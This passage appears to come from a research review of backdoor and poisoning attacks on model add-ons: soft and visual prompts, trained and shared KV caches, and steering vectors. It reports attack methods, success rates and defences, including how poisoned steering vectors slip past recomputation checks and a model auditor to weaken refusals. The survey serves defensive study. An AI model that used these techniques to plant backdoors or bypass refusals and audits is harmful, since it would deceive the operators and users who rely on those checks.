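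The trigger and the prompt occupy the same picture, so the attack's success depended on the trigger's position, a weakness that text prompts don't share. With one model, a trigger 26 pixels from the border worked 84% of the time, and one 54 pixels away worked 18%. After Huang and colleagues redesigned the trigger, however, it worked from the centre of the picture 62% of the time on that model and more than 90% of the time on the other three.

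They also tried seven defences and judged all of them ineffective or impractical. The most accurate was a detector trained to tell backdoored borders from clean ones. It was right almost every time but needed a large collection of example prompts and a lot of computation.

Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, moved from classifying images to detecting objects in them. An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around the objects it finds that match names typed by the user. In their attack, TrAP, a customer again pays an outsider to tune the model. The outsider returns trained vectors for the image and text parts of the model, plus a small network that adjusts the text vectors to each image. These additions total about 200,000 parameters and leave the base model unchanged.

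On six datasets, the detector Grounding DINO misclassified 75% to 100% of objects carrying the trigger as the attacker's chosen class. For a second detector, GLIP, the range was 84% to 100%. A customer testing on clean drone photographs would have seen the standard accuracy score rise from 15.1 for the untuned Grounding DINO to 46.0.

Raj and Arora also tried to make the model miss objects, but the attack success rate was a misleading measure of whether this worked. One weaker method they tested scored 100% on pictures of vehicles, yet its accuracy on the targeted class was 78.57 both with and without the trigger. A model that often misses the object anyway can get a high score without a working backdoor. Raj and Arora therefore required accuracy on the targeted class to fall by at least half when the trigger was present, and to be higher than the untuned model's when the trigger was absent.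 TrAP met both conditions on five of the six datasets.

They then tested defences that an operator can apply while the model runs, using the vehicle pictures with "bus" as the attacker's class:

| Defence | Accuracy score, clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 79% |
| Blank out a random half of the image | 43.9 | 63% |
| Type "buses" instead of "bus" | 64.0 | 71% |
| Type "omnibus" | 63.5 | 49% |
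| Type "a bus" | 62.9 | 4% |

Adding one short word nearly disabled the backdoor, apparently because the tuned vectors had become tied to the exact name. An operator can't know in advance which rewording will work, and Raj and Arora expect that an attacker could prepare for several. In a separate test, another defence, which looks for suspicious patches and covers them, often covered the real object, and the attack's success rate rose from 48% to 50%.

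### Why nobody can read a soft prompt

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to translate each vector p into the nearest word, meaning the token in the vocabulary whose embedding e has the highest dot product e·p.

This translation discards nearly all the information in the vector. GPT-2 Large has 50,257 tokens, so identifying one takes less than 16 bits, while a vector of 1,280 numbers at 16-bit precision takes 20,480 bits. A huge number of vectors therefore translate to the same word, and the model can respond differently to each of them.

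In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that translating a soft prompt into words can give a misleading picture of what it does. They picked 62 texts in advance, including random sentences and instructions for unrelated tasks. For each text, they looked for a soft prompt that would translate to it and still make GPT-2 Large perform one of five classification tasks. On average, the translation overlapped with the chosen text by about 94%, usually differing by one word, and the prompt lost less than 2% of its accuracy. A prompt that classifies film reviews correctly could translate to an instruction to reverse the sentiment, or to a piece of computer code.

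The mismatch between a prompt's translation and its effect was harder to produce with prompts of only four vectors and easier with longer prompts and larger models. Khashabi and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a malicious prompt behind a harmless translation, although they didn't test a backdoored one. A nonsensical translation isn't a warning sign, since ordinary training also tends to produce prompts that translate to irrelevant words. These results concern nearest-word translation. Another method might recover more of a prompt's meaning, but until someone finds one, a readable translation is no evidence that a soft prompt is safe.

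### Base models that stay backdoored under a clean prompt

Training your own prompt removes the risk of a poisoned one, but it can make a backdoor in the base model last longer than full retraining would. Full retraining changes all the weights, and with enough clean data the backdoor gradually fades. Prompt training leaves the weights frozen, so the backdoor stays in them.

In *LMSanitator* (NDSS security conference, 2024), Wei, Meng and colleagues tested whether backdoors in a pretrained model still work after a user trains a clean prompt for it. The attacker didn't need to know what the model would be used for. When the trigger appears, the altered model produces nearly the same internal output vector whatever the rest of the sentence contains, so any classifier the user has built tends to give one fixed answer. They trained clean prompts for altered BERT and RoBERTa models on six tasks,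 and in 39 of 72 combinations the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

Wei and colleagues' backdoor attacks exceeded a 99% success rate in 20 of 24 combinations with soft prompts at the input layer, compared with 19 of 48 with trained vectors at every attention layer, which are effectively prefixes. But they used one attack against the soft prompts and two different ones against the prefixes, so the gap doesn't establish that prefixes are safer.

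Their defence, also called LMSanitator, searches for the fixed output vector instead of the trigger. It copies the suspect model, freezes both models, and feeds them the same ordinary sentences. It also inserts a few trainable vectors into one of the models and adjusts them to try to make the two models' outputs move far apart, the outputs for different sentences become alike, and the result differ from any vector already found. Success suggests that the inserted vectors have set off a backdoor. The software then discards results that depend on input values outside the normal range of word embeddings, or whose outputs still vary too much between sentences. It flags the model if any results remain.

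An operator can also keep a flagged model and filter its inputs. Let F be the model's output vector for a new input, V a fixed vector from the search and d their length. The monitor counts the positions where the two have the same sign:

N = number of positions n at which sign(Fₙ) = sign(Vₙ)

If N exceeds 0.8d, the monitor flags the input as containing a trigger. In most cases, clean inputs matched at fewer than 70% of positions and triggered ones at more than 90%. After flagging an input, the monitor deletes one word at a time, then longer runs of words, until the match disappears, and passes on the rest of the sentence.

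The search classified 92.8% of 960 models correctly. It missed 40 of the 480 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 29 of the 480 clean ones. The filter cut the attack success rate to below 5% in 50 of the 72 combinations and left it at 15% or more in five. The method requires about 2,000 clean sentences and no change to the base model. It can't help against a poisoned prompt, because the base model it searches would be clean.

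### A backdoor that waits for the prompt

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) altered image models so that the trigger has no effect until a user trains a visual prompt. Without a prompt, the models assigned 0.10% of triggered pictures to the attacker's class, the same rate as a clean model. After prompt training, the widely used image model ResNet-50 assigned 97% to 99% of them to that class, depending on the dataset. The user who trains the prompt is honest, and the attack still works if they choose a different prompt shape from the one the attacker expected.

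The attacker has to know roughly what the user's task will be. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with photographs similar to the user's, the attack still worked 98% of the time. When they prepared it with faces and the user's task was recognising animals and vehicles, the trigger worked 79% of the time, but the model classified only 11.5% of clean pictures correctly, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The attack also requires the user to follow the provider's advice on which of the model's original categories should stand for which new ones.

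The attack had visible side effects. ResNet-50's accuracy on its original task fell from 76% to 72%, a drop that someone who knew the published figure might notice. On the new task, its accuracy with a prompt rose from 52% to 91%, because the attacker had already trained it on that task. A user would probably see the higher accuracy as a reason to choose the model.

Yang and colleagues tested six defences. Two detectors passed all six altered models as clean. One of these, Neural Cleanse, finds the smallest change to a picture that would push it into each class, and flags the model if one class is unusually easy to reach. A third detector caught the two models of one design but missed most of the others. Two of the three methods that try to remove a backdoor failed. The third, CLP, worked, but accuracy on the new task fell from 78% to 52%, so Yang and colleagues count it as a failure too.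 That seems harsh, because a clean model of the same design reached only 54%, which means CLP had mainly removed the extra accuracy that came with the backdoor.

The backdoor's dormancy can't fully explain why the detectors failed, although the paper gives that explanation and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* repeats it. According to the paper, the three detectors examined the model with a prompt attached, when the backdoor was active. Scanning again after customisation is still sensible, but these results give no reason to expect that it would be enough. Help Net Security also notes no record of the attack outside the laboratory.

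### Generative models

The text experiments on ready-made soft prompts date from 2022 and 2023, so they can't have included current models, and they mostly measure which label a model picks from a short list. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a further attack, PoisonPrompt, on next-word prediction. That is closer to how a chatbot works, but making a model get one word wrong in response to a trigger is still much simpler than making it slant a long answer or misuse a tool.

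*BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on generated answers. It studies systems that answer questions using a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The system finds the part of the graph relevant to a question and gives it to the language model both as text and as a soft prompt. A small separate network computes a new soft prompt for each question.

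Lyu and colleagues asked a system built on Llama-2-7B which newspapers are associated with Cornell University. With the proper soft prompt, a single vector, it named two. Given the same text with a random vector, a vector of zeros or no vector, it answered that there were none. They then planted an instruction in the text that was meant to make the model refuse. The model refused without a proper soft prompt and answered correctly with one. In a related test of ten questions, the planted instruction defeated three systems that used only text but neither of the two that also used soft prompts. The soft prompt acted as a protection here, but ten questions about one university are weak evidence for a general claim.

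The attack uses this influence to make the system refuse or give an irrelevant answer when a user asks about the attacker's chosen subject. It is meant to leave other questions unaffected. Lyu and colleagues report high success on two systems and four datasets, and some success even against a filter that looks for unnatural text. In one version, the attacker tampers only with the graph, so every model file is clean. In the other, the attacker also supplies the network that makes the soft prompts, and the backdoor survives when the user trains that network further on clean data. That network is a non-weight artifact that people could share on a model hub like any other. Both versions assume the attacker knows the whole system in detail, which Lyu and colleagues describe as a worst case.

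For ordinary soft prompts, the practical risk depends on whether people use prompts made by strangers. Wei and colleagues think people have little reason to, since prompt training exists so that those with modest resources can do it themselves. The small number of soft prompts on public hubs supports this view. The objection is weaker for the tuning services that Zheng and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Raj and Arora consider, because customers of these services lack the skill or time to train a prompt. They receive private files that no hub has scanned and no other user has tried.

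## What has been shown about tampering with trained and stored KV caches?

Researchers have attacked the KV caches that a server computes from text and keeps for later requests. Three studies from 2026 changed a model's answers this way, and in two of them the attacker was an ordinary user of the service. No published study appears to have tested a backdoor in a trained KV cache that people download as a file.

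### Making a trained cache

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 GB of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens, according to Eyuboglu and colleagues, who designed trained caches to use less memory.

The obvious way to train one is to have the model predict the document's own text. Caches made this way reproduced the document perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model then answered other kinds of question about it badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore had the model quiz itself. The model reads a chunk of the document, writes a question about it and answers the question. Training then adjusts the cache Z to minimise

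Σᵢ D( F(· | c, x₁…xᵢ₋₁) ‖ F_Z(· | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) )

summed over all the practice conversations. Here c is the chunk, x is the conversation, F gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and F_Z gives them with the cache loaded and the chunk absent. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The aim is a model that answers as if it had the document in front of it.

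On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, the caches matched the quality of ordinary reading, used 38.6 times less memory on average, and let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Training one for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. The caches barely affected unrelated abilities. Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 54.7% to 54.3% as the cache grew, while with LoRA adapters it fell to 45.3%. This is good for users, but it also makes a general exam almost useless for finding out what a cache contains.

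Hardalov and colleagues gave each document its own cache and measured how much accuracy survives compression. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B when the software loads only the relevant document or cache:

| Questions about | No document | Full text | Cache, 2× smaller | Cache, 20× smaller | Cache, 100× smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| IT support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
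| Financial reports | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |

Support notes lost none of their score even at 100x compression, while financial reports, which are full of tables, lost a third of theirs at 20x.

### Loading several caches together

Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of separately trained caches, each made from one company's annual report, and asked questions that needed both reports. The model did better than with either cache alone. But when Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 caches together, one per patient, accuracy fell from 73.6% with only the right patient's cache to 26.0%, which is close to guessing among five options and worse than having no records at all. When they trained the caches with others present, accuracy was 79.0% with only the right cache and 77.8% with all 20.

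The two tests used different models, documents and numbers of caches, so both results can be right. The second result matters to anyone downloading caches from strangers, because a file can work well alone but ruin the answers when used alongside others. A sudden drop in quality is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

### The risks its developers name

Hardalov and colleagues warn that a malicious person could use trained caches to serve disinformation, harmful instructions or private data at scale. They also say that caches may retain sensitive information in a form that is hard to audit or redact, and that nobody knows how much confidential content an outsider could extract. They advise applying the same content filters and access controls to caches as to the underlying documents.

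Redaction depends on how the developer divided the documents. If one cache covers a whole collection, removing a single patient's records requires retraining it. If each patient has a separate cache, deleting that patient's file is enough, provided that joint training has not spread the information into other files. The accuracy results suggest that it mostly has not. When a patient's cache was missing, the model answered 27% to 31% of questions about that patient correctly, no better than without any records. But multiple-choice questions are a much weaker test than a determined attempt to extract a name or a diagnosis.

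### Published files and caches inside a server

Whoever publishes a trained cache chooses its numbers. An ordinary cache follows from the text the model has processed, so an outsider has to get the server to process particular text or alter the memory that holds the result. (Flaws in cache-transfer code, such as those in vLLM's Mooncake connection, give an attacker control of the machine and are a separate problem.)

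The cautious approach is to reuse an ordinary cache only when a new request begins with exactly the same text, so that the stored values match what the server would have computed. Some newer systems save more computation by reusing a passage's cache entry wherever the passage appears, even after different text. If passage X first followed text p and now follows text p′, the server uses KV(X | p) instead of the correct value, KV(X | p′).

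*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the keys typically differed by about 50% and the values by about 25%, while a difference of 20% was enough to change the output. Even without an attacker, this mismatch reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of questions from 73% to 58% when the server reused passages in this way.

In this attack, a user sends a request that places specially prepared text before a passage other people are likely to need, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions. The server stores the passage's cache entry, which the prepared text has influenced. When someone else's request includes the same passage, the server loads that entry. The victim's request contains no malicious text for a filter to find. The attacker can't read or modify the cache, but must know that the service shares entries between users wherever the passage appears in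 a request. In the main tests, the attacker also had a copy of the same model.

Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94% on three models of about 8 billion parameters, which matches the average rate for any change in the answer. The attacker's chosen wrong answer appeared in about 90% of the same tests. When they prepared the text on Llama-3.1-8B and used it against a 70-billion-parameter Llama, about 75% of answers changed, but only 37% changed to the chosen one.

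The attack also requires that the passage not have a clean entry in the cache yet. A very popular passage probably has one already, and an obscure one may never come up again, so the most likely targets are moderately popular passages. Systems that process each document separately before storing it are less exposed.

An operator can recompute part of each reused entry in its new context. With one method, recomputing 20% of the tokens left the attack succeeding 73% of the time. Recomputing 80% cut this to 11.5%, but took about three and a half times as much computation and lost most of the benefit of reuse. Zhang and colleagues also suggest refusing to reuse an entry if recomputation shows it has drifted too far, but they don't report testing this.

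Text that precedes a cached passage can also leak by accident. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) computed caches for passages that followed a prompt containing a person's name, then kept only the part of each cache that covered the passage. When the model reused that part, it reproduced the name in 35 of 100 cases, but never when the original prompt had contained no name. *KV-Repurpose* now builds each reusable cache from the document alone.

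Someone who publishes a cache doesn't need this attack, because they can write the numbers directly. The result still matters for files because it shows that a harmless passage attached to a cache doesn't prove the cache is harmless.

### Reused reasoning

Some experimental systems keep the caches of a model's earlier reasoning and load them when a similar question arrives. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, attacked such a system using only its chat window. The attacker leads the model through misleading reasoning and then to a response that the system keeps. The system discards the reasoning, but it computed the response's keys and values while the reasoning was in the context.

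The attack succeeded up to 79% of the time when a later user asked the same question the attacker had prepared for, and 16% to 46% of the time when the user asked a related question and the system had to find the poisoned entry itself. Zhu and colleagues built the test store from poisoned entries, so a real store with many unpoisoned ones would probably lower these rates. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

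Zhu and colleagues also computed a cache from the retained response alone, to separate the hidden influence from the visible text. The attack worked less often with this cache for every model and dataset, although the words were identical. A detector that read only the retained text flagged 1% of the responses, but it looks for malicious instructions, and the retained text openly stated the attacker's wrong answer. Somebody who checked the answer might have caught more. They propose inspecting everything that contributed to the cache, including the prompt and the discarded reasoning.

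They also ran a limited-budget version of the HijackKV attack, which succeeded between 2% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and task, so the high rates that Zhang and colleagues report evidently don't hold in all settings.

If an operator exported and published a store of reasoning caches, it would include any poisoned entries. Nobody seems to have tested this. A recipient could discard the stored numbers and recompute them from the visible responses, which would remove the hidden part of the influence but leave any wrong answers in the text.

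### Bit flips in a shared cache

The third attack requires running a program on the same processor as the victim. It uses Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads rows of memory so intensively that bits flip in a neighbouring row it has no permission to touch. Researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer on some graphics processors. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) considers an attacker who rents time on the victim's processor and flips one bit in the cache of a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Every user's request shares this cache.

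They simulated the flips in software, using vLLM and Qwen3-8B, at 30 randomly chosen places. The table covers answers that were correct before the flip, for one of the two bit positions they studied. The other position gave similar results.

| Task | Answers that changed | Changed answers that became wrong | All answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Trivia | 0.5% | 59% | 0.3% |
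| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

The flip changed far more answers in programming than in trivia, but it made about the same share of answers wrong in both. Part of the damage in multiple-choice reasoning is background noise, since grouping requests differently was enough to make 1.5% of those answers wrong. Almost all the damage was to questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway, so the errors looked ordinary and monitoring the outputs would be unlikely to reveal them. In a separate test, 11 of the 30 flips led the model to refuse a medical question as instructed and then add a medical claim.

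The attacker can't choose what the wrong answers say. Nobody has shown a physical bit flip in a long-lived shared cache, and vLLM's maintainers declined the report because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes a more targeted attack that also corrupts a cache while the model runs. According to the paper, the attack uses no input trigger and changes no weights, so defences that look for those would miss it.

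Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit flips, but on one workstation card it slows machine-learning work by 3% to 10%, so some operators leave it off. Yamamoto and Matsuura's defence computes a checksum, a short number derived from the data, when the server stores each block, and checks it before each use of the block. In their earlier work, it caught all 120 injected flips, raised no false alarms and caused almost no slowdown.

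A published cache would be vulnerable to the same attack once a server loaded it, because its numbers would sit in the same kind of memory. Checking the file's hash at download would not detect it, since the file on disk would still be intact.

### Authenticated encryption

Stored caches also need protection from being read. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) showed that an attacker can reconstruct a user's text from an ordinary cache. The same researchers proposed a defence, KV-Cloak, which disguises the cache's numbers with secret transformations and a fresh shuffle of each block. Yi, Cheng and colleagues broke this defence in *When Shuffling Fails* (2026). A block of 16 tokens has 16! possible orders, about 21 trillion, but with a suitably repetitive input only 16 distinguishable states remain. From those, Yi and colleagues worked out the secrets and recovered every token in the complete blocks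 of 3,000 real prompts, though not the order of tokens within each block.

Their replacement, VeilKV, uses standard cryptography. It encrypts the cache's bytes with AES-128 in counter mode, which combines them with a stream of unpredictable bits generated from a secret key. This hides the contents but doesn't stop tampering, because flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit after decryption. VeilKV therefore also computes an authentication tag for each encrypted block, using a separate key. In outline, for block i,

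tᵢ = MAC(k, mᵢ, tᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the encrypted block, mᵢ is a description of it, tᵢ₋₁ is the previous block's tag and k is the authentication key. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly forge without the key. Because each tag depends on the one before, an attacker can't reorder blocks or splice in a block from another cache.

For text that several users may share, the description ties the block to the model, the tokenizer, the preceding tokens, the layer, the block's place in the cache, the number format and the sharing policy. For a private continuation, it adds the owner and a one-time request number. It also records an epoch, which identifies the current version of the keys. A trusted component checks these details and the tag before it decrypts the numbers and passes them to the model. A persistent ledger rejects reused request numbers.

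Yi and colleagues tested VeilKV by changing the model, owner and request fields, altering encrypted bytes and cutting stored files short. VeilKV rejected all 493,640 attempts before any data reached the model. It also rejected old requests replayed after a restart. With untampered caches in vLLM, the model's output was identical with and without VeilKV.

VeilKV adds delay. On Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts of 32 to 767 tokens, it took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache and 37 to 494 to recover it, depending on length. KV-Cloak took 32 to 33 milliseconds to protect a cache and 50 to 52 to recover it. Most of the difference comes from encrypting on the CPU and moving data to and from the GPU. The delay matters when a server moves caches for every request, but it would matter less for a trained cache that an operator encrypts once and loads occasionally. VeilKV is still a prototype. It simulates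 the hardware that would guard the keys, and it assumes that nobody can restore an older copy of the ledger.

Binding a cache to its preceding tokens should also block the reuse that HijackKV depends on, although Yi and colleagues didn't test this. The operator would also lose the speedup from that reuse. A bit flip after decryption would still go undetected, because the tag protects only the stored bytes. And if the trusted component encrypts a cache that is already poisoned, every later check will succeed. Anyone who can verify a tag also holds the key needed to make one, so the scheme suits one operator's storage better than a public hub.

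### Could a published cache contain a backdoor?

A trained KV cache has the same form as a prefix, so in principle it can hold the same backdoors that researchers have put in soft prompts. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack on prefixes themselves, in which poisoned training data gave prefixes for T5-small and GPT-2 a lasting hidden behaviour in summarising and completing text. Standard filters missed the poisoned examples.

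Both of those models are tiny by current standards. Nobody has measured how well a backdoored cache would work on a current model, alongside other caches loaded by an operator, or while also representing a long document. Such a cache is probably possible, but there is no measured attack success rate.

### Auditing the cache or its documents

A person can read, search and redact the documents used to train a cache. Checking them is worthwhile even when nobody has tampered with the cache, because training aims to make the model behave as if it were reading the documents, so false claims or planted instructions in them may have the same effect through the cache. But checking can't establish that the publisher used those documents and nothing else.

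Recomputation can close this gap only for an ordinary cache. For a trained cache, an auditor can ask the model the same questions with the cache loaded and with the documents in its context, then compare the answers. Few other artifacts have such a clear standard of correct behaviour. But caches that nobody has tampered with also produce errors. At 20 times compression, the caches of financial reports scored 45.0, against 66.8 for the full text, so a wrong figure in an answer could come from compression or from an attacker. The comparison would also miss a backdoor if none of the questions contained its trigger.

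Clean answers to test questions are even weaker evidence that a cache holds no private information. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained caches to predict a document's text, and the caches memorised it perfectly, so such a file can hold whole passages that no test question happens to bring out. Redacting the documents afterwards does not change the cache.

A recipient who has the documents can avoid most of these difficulties by training a new cache. This takes about half an hour on eight processors for an 8-billion-parameter model. Someone without the documents can't train a new cache or make the comparison, and has to rely on what is known about the publisher.

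## What has been shown about harmful steering vectors?

A steering vector is easier to check than a trained KV cache, because anyone who has the texts it was made from can recompute it in minutes and compare the numbers. But in June 2026, Aidakhmetov and colleagues demonstrated vectors that pass this check and still make a model comply with harmful requests. Other researchers have found that vectors made in good faith can also weaken refusals. All these results come from laboratory tests on models with at most 32 billion parameters.

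### How two sets of texts become a vector

A steering vector normally comes from pairs of texts that differ in one attribute. For answering in lowercase, let x⁺ᵢ be a request with the lowercase instruction, x⁻ᵢ the same request without it, and h(x) the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token of the text. With N pairs, the vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ h(x⁺ᵢ) − (1/N) Σᵢ h(x⁻ᵢ)

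The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topics of the requests, and leaves any average difference between them, whether or not the developer intended it. If the residual stream had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 1) and (3, 5), the vector would be v = (2, −4).

The same calculation can find a direction for refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, average the model's internal vectors over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The result is the refusal direction, r. Adding r makes the model refuse more, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. The overlap between v and r is their cosine similarity:

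cos(v, r) = v·r / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The calculation of v does not ensure that it is at right angles to r. In the two-number example, suppose the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then v·r̂ = −2 and the cosine is about −0.45, so adding v to get lowercase answers also reduces the component along the refusal direction by 2.

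### Vectors made in good faith

Li and colleagues measured this side effect in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested each one on a standard set of harmful requests. They sent the requests both plain and inside two simple jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. On plain requests, the change was usually less than 15 points.

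The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but so did steering towards self-awareness. Vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AIs made models refuse more.

The cosine with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. It explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly different vectors changed the attack success rate in the five models above 3 billion parameters, but 2% in the smallest model. These figures come from the jailbreak with the clearest effect. Lowering a vector's cosine by 0.1 adds about 19 points to the attack success rate per unit of steering strength on the fitted line for the largest model, compared with less than 4 points for Llama-2-7B. Some of that difference may arise only because the larger model's vectors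 are longer, since one unit of strength adds the whole vector.

A vector that weakens refusals can look like an improvement. On the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so someone who tried it on ordinary questions would have found the model more helpful.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned from harmless examples of compliance, or even of answers in the data format JSON, substantially increased the success of jailbreaks. The vectors made the opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the model's internal representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones.

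### Errors and sabotage in the example texts

Many developers build steering vectors from example texts written by other people or generated by another model. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of those texts are corrupted, using six traits and three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

Random errors did little harm. Replacing some of the texts with strings of random characters shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction. Swapped labels have a similar effect, for a simple reason. If a share p of the pairs are the wrong way round, those pairs contribute −v on average, and the result is roughly

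(1 − p)v − pv = (1 − 2p)v

Swapping 20% of the pairs shortens the vector to 60% of its original length without changing its direction, and swapping 40% shortens it to 20%. In the experiments, steering became clearly weaker once more than about a fifth of the labels were wrong. A developer can undo most of this damage by adjusting the steering strength.

Deliberate corruption is harder to undo. If an attacker replaces some of the pairs with pairs for a second trait, the resulting vector is a weighted average of the vectors for the two traits, so it points partly towards the second. Anderson and colleagues found that this could add an unwanted behaviour while the advertised one still worked well enough for the change to go unnoticed. Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed. The attack didn't always work. In one example, the second trait appeared in the Llama model but not in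 the Mistral or OLMo models.

They also tested a defence that replaces the ordinary average with a robust one, designed to limit the influence of outliers. The Lee–Valiant estimator worked best. It uses the ordinary average to find the central part of the data, gives points outside that part less weight the further away they are, and then averages again. It changed almost nothing on clean data and repaired most of the damage from random text, swapped labels and second traits that pointed roughly the opposite way to the first.

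The estimator was less reliable when the two traits were similar. In one test, examples of power-seeking contaminated a set about wealth-seeking. The estimator wrongly treated the wealth-seeking examples as outliers and moved the vector further towards power-seeking. Most other robust averages gave nearly the same result as the ordinary average, and using about ten times as much data didn't remove the problem.

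### A poisoned vector with a valid certificate

Aidakhmetov and colleagues assume a more careful recipient. The attacker has a copy of the model and publishes a bundle containing the pairs of texts, the resulting vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that lets the recipient confirm that the vector came from the texts. The recipient recomputes the vector, reads the texts to see whether they look natural, and tries the vector on harmless requests. If all three checks pass, the recipient uses the vector.

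The attacker makes small changes to the wording of the texts, mostly swapping in near-synonyms such as "poetry" for "poem". Each change shifts the average slightly, and together they turn the vector against the refusal direction. The attacker leaves the instruction that defines the trait unchanged, so the texts still appear to be about lowercase or Spanish.

The tests covered two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and four traits: answering in Spanish, in French, in lowercase and with bold text. Across the eight combinations, the poisoned vectors had attack success rates of 20% to 55%, averaged over three runs each. These rates were 19 to 51 percentage points higher than those of clean vectors at the same strength, which stayed below 11% in seven of the eight combinations. The largest gap was for lowercase on Llama, where the clean vector's rate was 4% and the poisoned vector's was 55%,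 although the three runs varied considerably. In seven combinations the poisoned vector was about as long as the clean one, so the higher success rate came from its direction rather than its length.

The vectors also produced the advertised trait. In six combinations, the trait's frequency in harmless answers was within 7 percentage points of its frequency with the clean vector. In the other two, it was 8 and 11 points higher. One combination would have failed the recipient's third check even with the clean vector, because the clean lowercase vector for Gemma worked on only 14% of requests.

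Reading the texts gave little protection. Aidakhmetov and colleagues had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit them for harmful content and signs of tampering. It flagged 17 of the 960 altered texts, none of the 320 clean texts, and all 128 harmful requests included as a control. Eleven of the 17 were versions of a single text about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old. A substituted word had accidentally created what looked like a child-safety problem, and the model noticed the odd sentence without detecting the change in the vector.

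Since no clean text was flagged, a cautious recipient could reject a whole bundle because of one flag. But the 960 texts came from 24 poisoned sets, and at least seven of those sets had no flags, so this rule would miss them. An attacker could also run the same audit before publishing and replace any texts it flagged.

The certificate proves only that the calculation was correct, not that the texts are harmless. Similarly, programmers who compile published source code and get a file identical to the published one have confirmed that the file matches the source, but the source may still contain malicious code.

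Recomputing the vector is still worthwhile because it shows whether somebody altered it after the calculation. It also forces an attacker to hide the attack in texts that other people can read. But a recipient who can recompute a vector can usually write new texts too, and the vectors in this study needed only 20 pairs each.

### Removing the refusal direction

An operator can also subtract the part of a vector that lies along the refusal direction. With r̂ again standing for the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the cleaned vector is

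v′ = v − (v·r̂)r̂

The subtracted part is called the projection of v on r̂. For v = (2, −4) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the calculation is:

v·r̂ = 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2

v′ = (2, −4) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The new vector is at right angles to the refusal direction, since 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0, and its length falls only from 4.47 to 4. In general, a vector whose cosine with r̂ is c keeps √(1 − c²) of its length. The most strongly poisoned vectors in the study had an average cosine of about −0.59, so even they would keep about 81%. This helps explain why the advertised trait remains.

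The operator computes r̂ from the model and two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless, and doesn't need to know whether the vector is poisoned. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues applied the method to their own poisoned vectors, the attack success rate fell by 27 points on average, closing about 82% of the gap between poisoned and clean vectors. If a vector had raised the rate from 4% to 55%, closing that much of the gap would lower it to about 13%. The advertised trait changed by no more than 9 points in any combination, and clean vectors were almost unaffected. In a test on one model and trait, an attacker who tried to evade detection by limiting the vector's overlap with the anti-refusal direction to 0.10 regained only 3% of the gap.

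The method is much less effective on vectors that weaken refusals by accident. When Li and colleagues applied it to their vectors, the effect on jailbreaks typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. They suggest this is because refusal may depend on several directions, not only r̂, and later layers may recreate the part that the operator removed.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) confirmed the weakness and proposed a replacement called CAST. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three traits and seven kinds of harmful request, six of which used jailbreaks.

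| Model | No vector | Ordinary vector | After removing r̂ | After CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

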